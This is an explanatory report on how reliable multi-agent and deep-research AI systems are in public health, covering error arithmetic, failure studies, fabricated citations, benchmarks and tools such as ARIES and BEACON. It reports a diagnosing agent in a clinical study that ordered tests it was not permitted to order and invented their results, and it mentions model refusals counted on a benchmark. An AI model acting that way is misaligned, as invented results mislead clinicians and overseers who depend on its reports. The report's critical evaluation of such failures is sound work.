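Suppose a chain has five stages, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error at one stage makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. If a is the accuracy of each stage and n is the number of stages, then:

probability that all stages are right = aⁿ = 0.95⁵ = 77%

So nearly a quarter of stories pick up at least one error, although each agent looks good on its own. Now add a checker after every stage that catches a share c of the errors and has them corrected:

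probability that all stages are right = (1 − (1 − a)(1 − c))ⁿ

| Checker | Errors left at each stage | All five stages right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 77% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 4% | 82% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 1% | 95% |

The difference between the last two rows depends on whether the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agents. If the checker is the same model with a different prompt, it may misread an ambiguous sentence just as the first agent did. A checker that has different information, such as the original article or the laboratory database, is more likely to catch the error. Some errors can be caught with a simple rule, such as a program that blocks the word "confirmed" unless the record contains a laboratory result.

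These calculations leave out correct outputs that the checker rejects. If 1,000 stories go through five stages, the agents produce 5,000 outputs, of which 250 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs would stop 200 wrong outputs and about 238 correct ones. Somebody would have to handle all 438, more than half of which are false alarms.

In practice, agents' errors are rarely independent, which can make a chain more reliable. If all five agents fail on the same difficult stories and succeed on the rest, 95% of stories get through without any error. But the same overlap makes a checker less useful, because it fails on the same stories as the agents it checks.

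### Votes and shared mistakes

A vote is supposed to correct the errors of individual agents. If three agents are each right with probability p, their errors are independent, and each answers yes or no, then:

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this gives 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%, so a majority vote of three agents makes about half as many mistakes as one agent. If the three always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is no better than one agent, though the agency has paid for three. If they give the same answer on half of the stories and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

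Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is usually wrong. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. This could happen with a new disease if most of the agents mistake it for the familiar disease it most resembles. Average accuracy might still rise, because voting helps on the many routine stories.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making multi-agent systems reliable through redundancy and consensus rather than by improving each agent. This works better the more the agents' errors differ, but three copies of one model have the same training and may make the same errors. The diagnostic agent in the previous section sometimes gave the same wrong answer in every repeated run, so a vote among those runs could not have corrected it.

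In a debate, agents can also talk one another out of a right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ways of organising agents to answer forecasting questions from prediction markets. In one case study, a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised one another's forecasts. In another, agents meant to reach consensus settled near the midpoint. In a third, the later stages of a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence, much like the risk agent in the measles example. These single cases show that such failures happen, but they don't establish how often, especially in outbreak assessment, which is a different task from forecasting.

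Disagreement between agents can be a useful warning. Kim and colleagues found that a median of 2.3% of the agents' text contradicted another agent's in successful runs, compared with 8.1% in failed ones. A health department could have a person review a story whenever its agents disagree, which is safer than accepting the majority's answer.

### What went wrong in 1,642 recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of the subject, covers general-purpose software. It draws on 1,642 recorded runs from seven popular frameworks. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but they were tested on different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. Human annotators identified 14 types of failure by reading 150 runs closely, and a language model then labelled the full set.

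Faults in the system's design, such as an agent departing from its assigned task, made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% came from misalignment between agents, which includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. In one example, an agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the agent supervising it, and login attempts kept failing. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the work properly before finishing. These figures are shares of the failures found, so they don't show which type does the most harm. In a health agency, a missing check before an alert goes out could do more harm than a dozen design faults that only waste time.

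Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not be enough, since organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. Their evidence comes from models of the GPT-4 generation, though, and newer models may well make fewer of these errors. Better training seems likely to help with failures to ask for clarification, but a record with no field for the source would still lose it, however good the model.

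In public health, the information belongs to different bodies, a difficulty mostly absent from those seven frameworks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the same list of failures to agents that work for different people or organisations and hold private data. Some of the failures it adds, such as never discovering that another agent can do what is needed, have no counterpart in a system with a shared workspace. For example, a state's agent might report that no test result exists, because it never found out that a hospital's agent could look one up.

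Small models can also fail by not writing their output in the required format. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually poor result from a multi-agent system running on Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On two of three test sets, formatting errors caused more than half of the failures, leaving the system with no final answer. An agency that builds agents from small local models should expect some of these errors, but a program can easily detect them, which makes them much less dangerous than a wrong count in the correct format.

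### When several agents beat one

Kim and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most capable of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement used the same tools and prompts. The teams normally had three working agents, and some arrangements also had an orchestrator. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

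| Task | One agent | Orchestrator with specialists | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On financial questions, using a team brought a very large gain. One specialist could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, without waiting for each other. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a fixed series of steps, each dependent on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team used separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using several agents was close to zero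 (−0.3%).

This study did not test public health tasks, but if its findings carry over, agents should help most where the questions can be answered separately. When investigating a possible outbreak, for example, one agent could search the news while others query laboratory results and vaccination records. Tracing who infected whom is more like crafting, because each step depends on the last.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the computing budgets, but the orchestrated teams took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and used about three times as many tokens for each success. Some of the teams' gain on financial questions may therefore come from extra computing, which a single agent could perhaps also have used.

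The paper reports error amplification of 17.2 times for agents that work with no contact and 4.4 times for orchestrated ones. This measure uses the text of the runs to estimate the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Counting failed tasks instead, the paper puts the increase at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average, orchestrated teams on 46.3% and agents with no contact on 37.0%. A program joined together the answers from the agents with no contact, without a vote, so their result provides little evidence about majority voting.

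The breakdown by type of error is more useful to a health agency. Error rates for omitted context, such as losing track of something already established, were 15.8–25.2% with single agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Numerical errors fell much less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%, and numerical errors rose to 26.4% in a hybrid arrangement where specialists also exchanged messages directly. An orchestrator might therefore preserve the fact that a diagnosis is unconfirmed, but an agency can't count on it to catch a wrong number.

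The arrangements in which agents checked one another's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. This is a net figure for whole systems, so it can't be used directly in the formula for a five-stage chain, but it is much closer to the figure for the weak checker there than to the figure for the strong one.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical term for it is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks (p = 0.105). The table also shows an exception, since debate improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9% of office tasks. The threshold is only a reasonable guess for similar tasks.

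To see whether the results held for newer models, the team repeated the web research test with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

| Model | One agent | Best multi-agent arrangement | Agents with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 36% |

Several agents still outperformed one, by a wide margin for the two Gemini models. The earlier finding that agents with no contact do worse than a single agent held for only one of the three newer models, GPT-5.2. The paper's formula for choosing an arrangement had been right for 87% of the combinations held back from the original data, but its choice of the hybrid was wrong for all three newer models. An agency would have to test the arrangements on its own work, and test them again when it changes models.

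Adding more agents does not keep improving performance. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, and with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, an orchestrated team improved little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents on app-building tasks, but token use is not a measure of accuracy.

### The best components made one of the worst teams

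An agency buying a multi-agent system might test several models at each job and pick the best. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using the records of 2,400 patients who came to one Boston hospital with abdominal pain. All of them had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. One agent chose which examinations and tests to request, a second judged whether each laboratory value was high, normal or low, and a third gave the diagnosis.

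The team tested eight models on half the cases and built a system from the best performers, using GPT-4o to gather information, GPT-4.1 to interpret it and Gemini 2.0 Flash to diagnose. They then compared this system with others on 1,190 new cases.

| System | Correct diagnosis | Cases with invented test results |
|---|---|---|
| Best component for each job | 67.7% | 165 (13.87%) |
| Best multi-agent system | 77.4% | 5 (0.42%) |
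| Best single agent | 75.6% | not reported |

The best multi-agent system used two of the same models in the opposite roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered and interpreted the information, and GPT-4o gave the diagnosis.

Bedi and colleagues traced many of the failures to the handoff between agents. The gathering agent sometimes stopped before it had requested an essential scan. The diagnosing agent then tried to order tests itself, which it wasn't allowed to do, and made up the results. The researchers counted only 84 cases with too little information, so at least 81 of the 165 cases with invented results must have had other causes, perhaps including the way one model wrote up its findings for the other.

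How they chose the "best" components probably contributed too. They picked the gathering agent mainly for covering the recommended kinds of test with as few requests as possible, but that score was unrelated to diagnostic accuracy across the systems. An agency would make a similar mistake if it chose the extraction agent that produced the shortest records and then passed them to a risk agent that needed the missing details.

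The 77.4% figure is also slightly inflated, because Bedi and colleagues picked the top multi-agent system from 26 after seeing the test results, and the top single agent from only eight. The gap between the two is about 21 patients in 1,190. In pairwise comparisons of diagnostic accuracy, multi-agent systems beat single agents 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. But luck in picking the winner doesn't explain why the system built from the best components did worse than nearly all the others.

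These models are all old now, and their accuracy scores are probably out of date. A newer agent described in the previous section correctly diagnosed about 90% of a different set of hospital cases. The study doesn't show whether current models would still invent results when a handoff leaves something out. It also passed cases between agents in only one direction, and a diagnosing agent that could send a case back for a missing scan would probably be less likely to invent one.

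Other medical evidence is also mixed. *MedAgentBoard* (2025) compared multi-agent systems with single models and older specialised methods on several kinds of medical task. Teams of agents completed clinical workflows more fully, but they didn't consistently beat a good single model at answering written medical questions. The specialised methods generally did better at answering questions about medical images and making predictions from patient records. An agency that already has a statistical model for predicting hospital admissions could therefore pay more for a worse forecast if it switched to a team of agents. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that most of the research still consists of benchmarks and controlled tests.

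### Does mixing models help?

Agents built on different models should make fewer of the same mistakes, which would make a vote among them more accurate. But they may interpret one another's output less accurately. In Bedi and colleagues' study, systems with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for systems with one model and 74.8% for systems with two. Only six systems had three different models, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

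Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in web research. An orchestrated team that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than one using only the stronger model. In a debate, mixing models raised the score by 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model. So far, mixing models seems to hurt when agents hand work to one another and to help slightly at best when they answer the same question.

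None of these mixed teams included a model fine-tuned for one task. A small classifier that returns only "relevant" or "irrelevant" leaves less room for misunderstanding than a general model that writes a paragraph, so it might fit into a team more easily. An agency could test this guess by running the same stories through the system with and without the small model.

### Does the system keep working when one agent fails?

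Arithmetic supports Altarum's claim that a multi-agent system keeps functioning when individual agents fail, at least when the failures are crashes. Suppose each of five agents crashes on 2% of stories, independently of the others. Without spares, 90.4% of stories get through all five stages. If the orchestrator can call a substitute that also crashes 2% of the time, both fail on only 0.04% of stories at each stage, and 99.8% get through. But spares of this kind don't make the system more accurate. If each agent that answers is right 95% of the time, only 77% of the completed stories are right at every stage, with or without spares.

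The orchestrator also needs a backup. Kim and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck because all the work passes through it, and a specialist agent's correct result is useless if the orchestrator fails to pass it on.

Altarum also says that the remaining agents learn to compensate. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, when the gathering agent left out an essential test, the diagnosing agent compensated by inventing the result. The system kept running and produced a diagnosis, but for a health department it would have been safer if the system had stopped and reported that a scan was missing.

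The claim therefore has little support for wrong answers. None of these experiments deliberately broke one agent in a public health system to see what the others did, but an agency could do this before putting a system into service. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* describes AEGIS, a tool that puts known errors into multi-agent systems to produce examples for research on diagnosing failures. Staff could do the same by hand with 100 old news stories whose outcome they know. After the news agent had processed each story, they would change one item in its output, such as "11 suspected" to "11 confirmed", and then count how many of the false statements reached the draft alert. If none did, the system probably lets through fewer than 3% of errors of that kind. If any did, the records passed between the agents would show which agents had missed them.

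## Agents that search and write reports

The draft alert about the invented measles cluster was based on one newspaper article. A situation report may draw on dozens of sources, and an agent that writes one has to find them itself. Vendors sell this as "deep research". The agent turns a request into questions, searches the web for answers, and returns a report with references. Readers can check the agent's findings against the references, but the references don't show whether it missed relevant information.

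### From the request to the reference list

Suppose the health department asks an agent for a two-page situation report, two weeks after the newspaper story.

The agent first plans what to look up, such as the number of confirmed cases, the share of children vaccinated and the national advice for schools. If the plan leaves out the neighbouring district, where many of the pupils live, the later steps are unlikely to add it.

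The agent then searches, but a query for "measles outbreak" and the district's name may not find a laboratory bulletin titled "Weekly virology summary", and it won't find anything behind a login. The agent opens a few of the results, often choosing them by a title and a line of text. A well-known page from last week can rank above one that the department published this morning.

The agent then synthesizes what it has read, condensing many passages into a few sentences. This can lose details, as when "62% of pupils have had both doses" becomes "62% of pupils are vaccinated". Finally, the agent adds citations. A program can copy each web address from the record of pages the agent opened, or the model can generate the reference itself. A model-generated reference may name a real journal and real researchers but an article that does not exist.

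Four different faults can result:

| Fault | In the measles report | Usual origin | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A journal article about the outbreak that doesn't exist | Citation | Look up the reference |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | "62% are vaccinated", from a page that gives 62% for two doses and 81% for one | Synthesis | Read the source |
| Outdated figure | 14 confirmed cases, from a page that a newer one (23 cases) has replaced | Selection | Compare it with the latest release |
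| Important source never found | No mention of the bulletin that links two cases to a second school | Planning or search | Search again independently |

A program can catch most invented sources in seconds by testing whether each reference leads to a document with the same title. A person needs several minutes to read a source and compare it with the claim. An outdated figure passes both checks, because the page exists and gives that number.

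A missing source is the hardest to detect because nothing in the report points to it. But a librarian can estimate how many there are by doing a separate search. Suppose the agent found 20 relevant sources, the librarian found 15, and 12 were on both lists:

estimated total = (agent's sources × librarian's sources) / sources on both lists = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The agent probably missed about five pages, including three that the librarian found. If both used the same search engine, the true number is likely higher, because they would tend to miss the same pages.

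The chance of at least one error grows with the length of a reference list, as it does with the length of a chain of agents. If each reference has a 97% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a list of 40 has about a 30% chance of containing no bad references.

### False references in two government reports

In May 2025, the White House published a report on childhood disease from its "Make America Healthy Again" commission, which health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the more than 500 sources it cited did not appear to exist. One was a paper on anxiety in adolescents, supposedly by the Columbia University epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS she had not written it. NOTUS also found that some real sources didn't support the claims they were cited for. The report cited one review as evidence about psychotherapy, but one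 of the review's authors said it had not covered psychotherapy.

The Washington Post then found that some of the reference links contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. This is strong evidence that somebody used an OpenAI tool for at least some of the references. It doesn't show who used it, or whether AI wrote any of the report's text. The health department attributed the problems to minor citation and formatting errors, and the government issued a corrected version.

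The second case is a health workforce plan by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, also released in May 2025. That November, The Independent, a news outlet in the province, reported at least four false citations, some of which named real researchers as authors of papers that don't exist. Deloitte confirmed that it had used AI, but said it had done so selectively, to support a small number of research citations, and not to write the report. It stood by the recommendations. Outsiders have only the firm's own account of how much AI it used.

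Neither case shows that anyone used a search agent, since a chatbot without web access could have produced the same references. Two cases are also too few to show how common the problem is. They do suggest that nobody did the simplest check before publication, which is to look up each reference.

Replacing a report's false references with real ones makes it look better but doesn't test whether its claims are true. If an author writes a conclusion and then asks a tool for a citation to support it, the conclusion was not based on that citation.

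### What models know about official guidance

An agent also needs some knowledge of its own to choose good search terms and notice when a result looks wrong. UKHSA built a test of this knowledge called PubHealthBench, described in *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025). A model used 687 UK government guidance documents to write about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and six wrong ones. Experts reviewed 800 questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, so the highest realistic score is about 97%. Five people without specialist training scored 88% on a sample, using a search engine for up to about two minutes a question.

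The models had no search engine. The team also gave them 760 of the questions without the answer options, and a second model compared their answers with the official text.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.8% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 | 92.9% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.3% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 86.8% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 19% |

The free-text column is closer to what an agent does when it writes a report. Models mostly lost points by leaving out or contradicting parts of the guidance, and sometimes by adding recommendations that weren't in it. The problems in o1's answers were often about timing, such as how soon to take a measure. Scores fell most for some small models. Llama 3.1 8B, which BEACON's developers used to build PandemIQ Llama, fell from a respectable 81% to 19% on free text, which looks too low to be usable.

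Harris and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 80.7% on the multiple-choice questions but answered 91.8% correctly when it didn't refuse, so it must have refused about 12% of the questions. A health department would usually prefer a refusal to a confident mistake, but ranking models by this score treats the two the same.

In his blog, Harris gives three reasons why models might get official guidance wrong. Governments revise it often, other countries publish slightly different versions, and some of it covers very rare events, such as a spill of one particular chemical. For example, a model asked about British advice may give the American recommendation, which is real and well sourced but wrong for the reader.

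These models all date from early 2025 or before. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 newer and older models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers. PubHealthBench was the easiest, with a mean score of 83.1%. That mean includes some very small models, so the best models presumably scored well above it, close to the 97% ceiling. The multiple-choice version is so no longer much use for telling the best models apart. It also predicts free-text performance poorly: GPT-4.5 scored slightly above o1 on multiple choice but 15 points below it in free text. Newer models probably write better free-text answers too, but their multiple-choice scores can't show how much better.

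The choice of questions also matters. In an audit of five popular chatbots, half of the answers to evidence-based questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. But the researchers deliberately chose areas of health where misinformation is already common.

### Looking the guidance up

UKHSA staff next let models consult the documents. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, split the guidance into 5,358 passages and compared ways of finding the one that each question came from. One method ranks passages by meaning, using embeddings, and another ranks them by shared keywords. The best results came from combining the two rankings:

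score = α / (60 + rank by meaning) + (1 − α) / (60 + rank by keywords)

The weight α sets how much the ranking by meaning counts. With α at 0.75, a passage ranked 1st by meaning and 40th by keywords scores 0.0148. A passage ranked 5th by meaning and 3rd by keywords scores higher, at 0.0155, because both methods rank it highly.

The best combination put the right passage first for 80% of questions and in the top ten for 99%, so an agent that read ten results would miss it far less often than one that opened only the first. A simple keyword method got the right passage into the top ten 92% of the time, compared with only 63% for an embedding model designed for medical literature and 94% for the two together.

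Giving models the retrieved passages raised their multiple-choice scores substantially, and smaller open models with the passages matched or beat larger models without them. This is probably the study's most useful result for an agency that wants to keep its work on its own computers, because a small model that can look up the guidance may serve it better than a large one working from memory. Agencies can also make their guidance easier to find by writing shorter sections, since the right passage ranked much lower when it exceeded 700 to 800 words.

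The test was easier than a real search because the team wrote every question from a passage in the collection, so the collection always contained the answer. On the open web, an agent also finds older versions of the same advice, advice from other countries and newspaper summaries of both. An agency can therefore learn little from the study about how agents handle outdated figures or sources missing from the collection.

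Feldman and colleagues also tried to automate the checking of free-text answers. A model judged each answer on four criteria, and two experts independently judged a sample of 100. The model agreed best with the experts on whether an answer added claims from outside the guidance and whether it left anything out. It agreed less reliably on whether the answer stated the guidance correctly, so people should still check that themselves.

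### ARIES: three official sources and one question

*ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that writes outbreak reports. A manager agent splits the user's request among three specialist agents, which work in parallel. One searches PubMed for research papers, one queries CDC's statistical database, WONDER, and one collects WHO's Disease Outbreak News. The manager compares their findings, checks for contradictions and writes the report. For example, it should detect when WHO rates a risk as low but CDC's data show a spike in deaths. The user can see the agents' intermediate work as well as the report.

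Restricting the agents to official data and published papers keeps out rumours and copied news stories, but it also prevents ARIES from finding anything published elsewhere, including local newspapers and hospital data. ARIES doesn't yet search even WHO's weekly epidemiological bulletin, which the developers plan to add.

Wattamwar and Akwafuo tested the system on a single question about mpox. They wanted to know whether a strain called clade Ib was spreading outside the regions where it usually occurs, how its transmission compared with that of another strain, and whether deaths had risen. They ran the question with four combinations of OpenAI models:

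| Manager | Specialists | Words in report | Sources | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 323 | 3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | o3 | 2,962 | 20 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1-mini | o4-mini | 2,125 | 7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | 734 | 6 | 0.3 |

They prefer the longest report, but the number of words and sources doesn't show whether a report is right. They don't say how many of the 20 sources existed, supported the text or were up to date, or whether the agents missed an important one. A minister's adviser might well prefer an accurate report of 734 words to one of 2,962. The comparison between models also doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is, also varied.

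Wattamwar and Akwafuo conclude that ARIES works faster than people and cross-checks sources better, and that such a system can outperform generic models. These conclusions are untested, because they did not time an epidemiologist or run a single general model on the question. No health agency is known to have used ARIES. Experts could test the conclusions by checking every statement in reports on 50 different questions for the four faults, without knowing whether a person, a single agent or ARIES wrote each report.

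One GPT-4o report in the paper did not show the system's actual sources, even though the system's logs contained the links the agents had visited. A developer could avoid this by having an ordinary program build the reference list from the log. Invented sources would then be almost impossible, although the agent could still attach a real source to the wrong claim.

### BEACON: people before and after the draft

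BEACON has been in public service since April 2025 and leaves much more of the work to people. Kennedy describes its workflow in *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code*. Outbreak specialists verify signals from HealthMap, partner organisations and individual reporters by investigating online and contacting people in the field. Editors then choose which signals to report, PandemIQ Llama writes a first draft, and experts correct it and add context before publication.

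In this order, the model writes only about events that a person has already checked. Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool Powered by AI* describes a different order at launch, in which the model sorted and translated the signals, scored the threat and wrote the report, and an expert then reviewed it, all "in a matter of minutes". The workflow may have changed since, or one account may be simplified. The order matters because a specialist who starts with a fluent draft may only look for mistakes in it, instead of having to work out what happened from the original signal.

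Before anyone verifies a signal, the model also extracts key facts from incoming stories and helps staff judge how severe, reliable, relevant and recent they are (BEACON, 2026). If it wrongly marks a story as old news, the specialists may never review it. BEACON has some protection against this because nearly half of what it publishes comes from its analysts, its partners or the public rather than from web scraping.

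BEACON published 2,169 reports in its first year, about six a day, and over 100 government and multilateral health organisations used them. Its account of that year contains no error rate. PandemIQ got about one case number in four wrong in its developers' benchmark test, but BEACON's editors may correct nearly all such errors before publication, so the error rate of published reports could be much lower.

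BEACON could measure the model's mistakes without much extra work. If it kept every draft with the published version, staff could count the figures that editors changed to see how often they caught a mistake by the model. To find the mistakes that editors missed, a second analyst could compare 200 published reports with their original sources.

### When a report returns as confirmation

In November 2025, BEACON's reports began to feed into EIOS, the system that WHO and many governments use to watch for outbreaks. BEACON also monitors WHO's dashboard and situation reports, according to Boston University. This could lead to circular reporting, in which a claim from BEACON passes through WHO and returns as apparent confirmation from a highly trusted source.

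In the measles example, HealthMap picks up the newspaper story about the eleven cases, and BEACON publishes a report on it. An analyst using EIOS sees both the story and BEACON's report, and a WHO situation report then mentions eleven suspected cases. BEACON's software collects the WHO report as a new signal. The file now holds three documents from three organisations, all based on the same newspaper story.

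Simple probability shows how misleading this can be. The odds of a real outbreak after three independent reports are:

odds afterwards = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times likelier that report is if the outbreak is real than if it isn't. Suppose the chance of an outbreak starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and each independent report has an L of 4. One report raises the chance to 31%, and three independent ones raise it to 88%. If the second and third only repeat the first, each has an L of 1 and the chance stays at 31%, but an analyst who mistakes them for independent reports would put it at 88%.

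BEACON's human verification can break this circular reporting. If a specialist phones the hospital and learns of a positive laboratory test, BEACON's report adds evidence and should count for more than the newspaper's. Readers need to know whether a report adds evidence or repeats an earlier source, so each report should give its earliest known source, what BEACON's staff confirmed themselves, and how they did so. A program could then group reports by origin and count each origin once.

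Without such a record, copies are hard to recognise because translation and rewriting change the wording, and a search for similar text works poorly across several weeks. If the newspaper later corrects "measles" to "a rash", the other two documents may not be corrected.

The way the systems are connected creates this risk, but BEACON's published accounts so far describe no false alarm that arose this way. Human analysts also work at both ends of the connection.

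### CDC's study of deep research

CDC has piloted OpenAI's Deep Research to produce reports from large amounts of published material. The health department's AI inventory cites an internal study in which "94% of prompts resulted in successful, high-quality reports", most of them within 30 minutes, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*.

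The public accounts don't identify who judged the quality. In *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*, Rogers, CDC's acting deputy chief AI officer, lists among the agency's highlights that it "partnered with OpenAI to evaluate Deep Research". OpenAI therefore had some role in evaluating its own product, but his slides don't describe that role. It may only have provided access and technical help.

CDC's public accounts also leave out how many prompts the study used, what was in them, what counted as high quality, and whether the judges opened the references. If staff tried 50 prompts and 47 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. With 1,000 prompts and the same observed rate, the range would be about 92% to 95%. A judge can also reasonably rate a whole report as high quality when one of its 40 references is wrong.

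Travis Hoppe, CDC's acting chief AI officer, gave FedScoop a more measured account than the inventory's. He described a long internal study that found many good uses for the tool and many places where it fell short. He also said that CDC staff commonly do three- to four-hour deep dives into a subject, which provides a point of comparison for the 30 minutes.

The time the tool saves depends on how long its report takes to check. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each reference, a report with 15 references takes 75 minutes to check. Adding the agent's half hour brings the total to an hour and three quarters, about half the time the work takes by hand. A report with 40 references takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to check, and the saving disappears. Staff who do the research themselves also check sources as they read, so a fair trial would time both methods until someone is willing to sign the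 report.

### What CDC's advice leaves for the agent

CDC used the study to write *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, a document advising state and local agencies. It recommends deep research for well-defined tasks that draw on plentiful public information, such as comparing policies across states, summarising regional news coverage or drafting a briefing. An expert should check the result before anyone uses it.

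CDC advises against using the tool for work that needs statistical precision, such as calculating incidence rates (new cases relative to population) or modelling outbreaks. It also rules out using the tool with sensitive personal data or restricted sources such as surveillance databases, and for full literature reviews or legal, clinical or ethical judgements. It warns against using the tool when there is too little time to refine the prompt and have an expert review the output.

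For the measles report, this excludes the number of confirmed cases, the incidence rate, the pending laboratory results, and anything the department needs in the first few hours. The agent could still summarise how other states have handled school exclusions, find earlier outbreaks for comparison and draft the background section. That is useful because background research takes time, but the background is the part of a situation report that changes least from week to week. An ordinary program could insert the current counts from the department's case database, so the agent never handles them.

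Some of CDC's boundaries are hard to apply. CDC recommends the tool for first drafts that feed into health advisories, but agencies often issue advisories because something is urgent. It also approves of "literature synthesis" while warning that the tool can't replace a comprehensive review. That distinction makes sense if missing a paper does little harm, but when the missing paper is the only one to find that a measure failed, a short synthesis can be as misleading as an incomplete review.

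A local health department that copied CDC's sample legal prompt would be going against CDC's own advice. The prompt has the tool review an agreement and decide whether CDC is allowed to accept certain terms, but CDC advises against using the tool for tasks that need professional judgement, which include interpreting laws.

CDC's companion guide, *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, tells staff to confirm that citations are valid and to treat a model's output as a drafting aid rather than an authority. It also describes a safer approach, in which a state health department gave a model the transcripts of its own planning sessions. Staff reported that summarising them took about an hour and a half, compared with an estimated seven hours of manual review per session. Staff still confirmed the themes and chose the key quotations.

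The department supplied the transcripts, so the model didn't have to find any sources, and staff could check the summary against a known set. An agency could do the same for situation reports by giving the agent a folder of approved documents instead of the whole web. That would make invented and missing sources easier to spot, but someone would have to replace each document as soon as a newer version came out.

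## Agents that forecast epidemics and recommend measures

A situation report describes what has already happened, but the official reading it usually has to make a decision, such as whether to close schools. To decide, the official needs a forecast of how the disease will spread with and without the measure. A wrong assumption does more damage in a forecast than in a report, because every later week of the forecast builds on it.

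Suppose the measles outbreak has reached 20 cases, and that one person with measles would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. The *reproduction number*, the average number of people each case infects, is then:

reproduction number = 15 × (1 − share of people who are immune)

If 95% of the district is immune, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the outbreak dies out, with about 8 new cases in the third round of infection. If 90% is immune, the reproduction number is 1.5 and there are about 68 new cases in the third round. A situation report that wrongly gives 95% instead of 90% therefore reverses the advice, even though this is only one of its many figures.

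Advice is also harder to check than a forecast. A forecast of 40 cases next week can be checked against the case count at the end of that week. Checking advice to close schools would require comparing the outbreak with schools closed to the same outbreak with schools open, and only one of these can be observed.

Researchers have built agents to forecast epidemics and to recommend measures. So far, the evidence on how well they work comes from past data, simulations and written scenarios, not from ongoing outbreaks.

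### Running a modelling study

Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *EpidemIQs*, describe a multi-agent system that takes a question about the spread of a disease and returns a finished manuscript. It works in five phases:

1. Discovery: agents search the web and research papers, and work out the relevant mathematics.
2. Modeling: agents choose a contact network (who can infect whom), the stages of the disease and the numbers that go into the model.
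3. Simulation: an agent runs the outbreak many times, with chance deciding who infects whom.
4. Analysis: agents measure results such as the size of the peak, using both the data and the charts.
5. Report writing: agents draft and correct the manuscript.

In each phase, "scientist" agents plan the work and check the results, and they can hand narrow tasks to "expert" agents that mostly run on a cheaper model.

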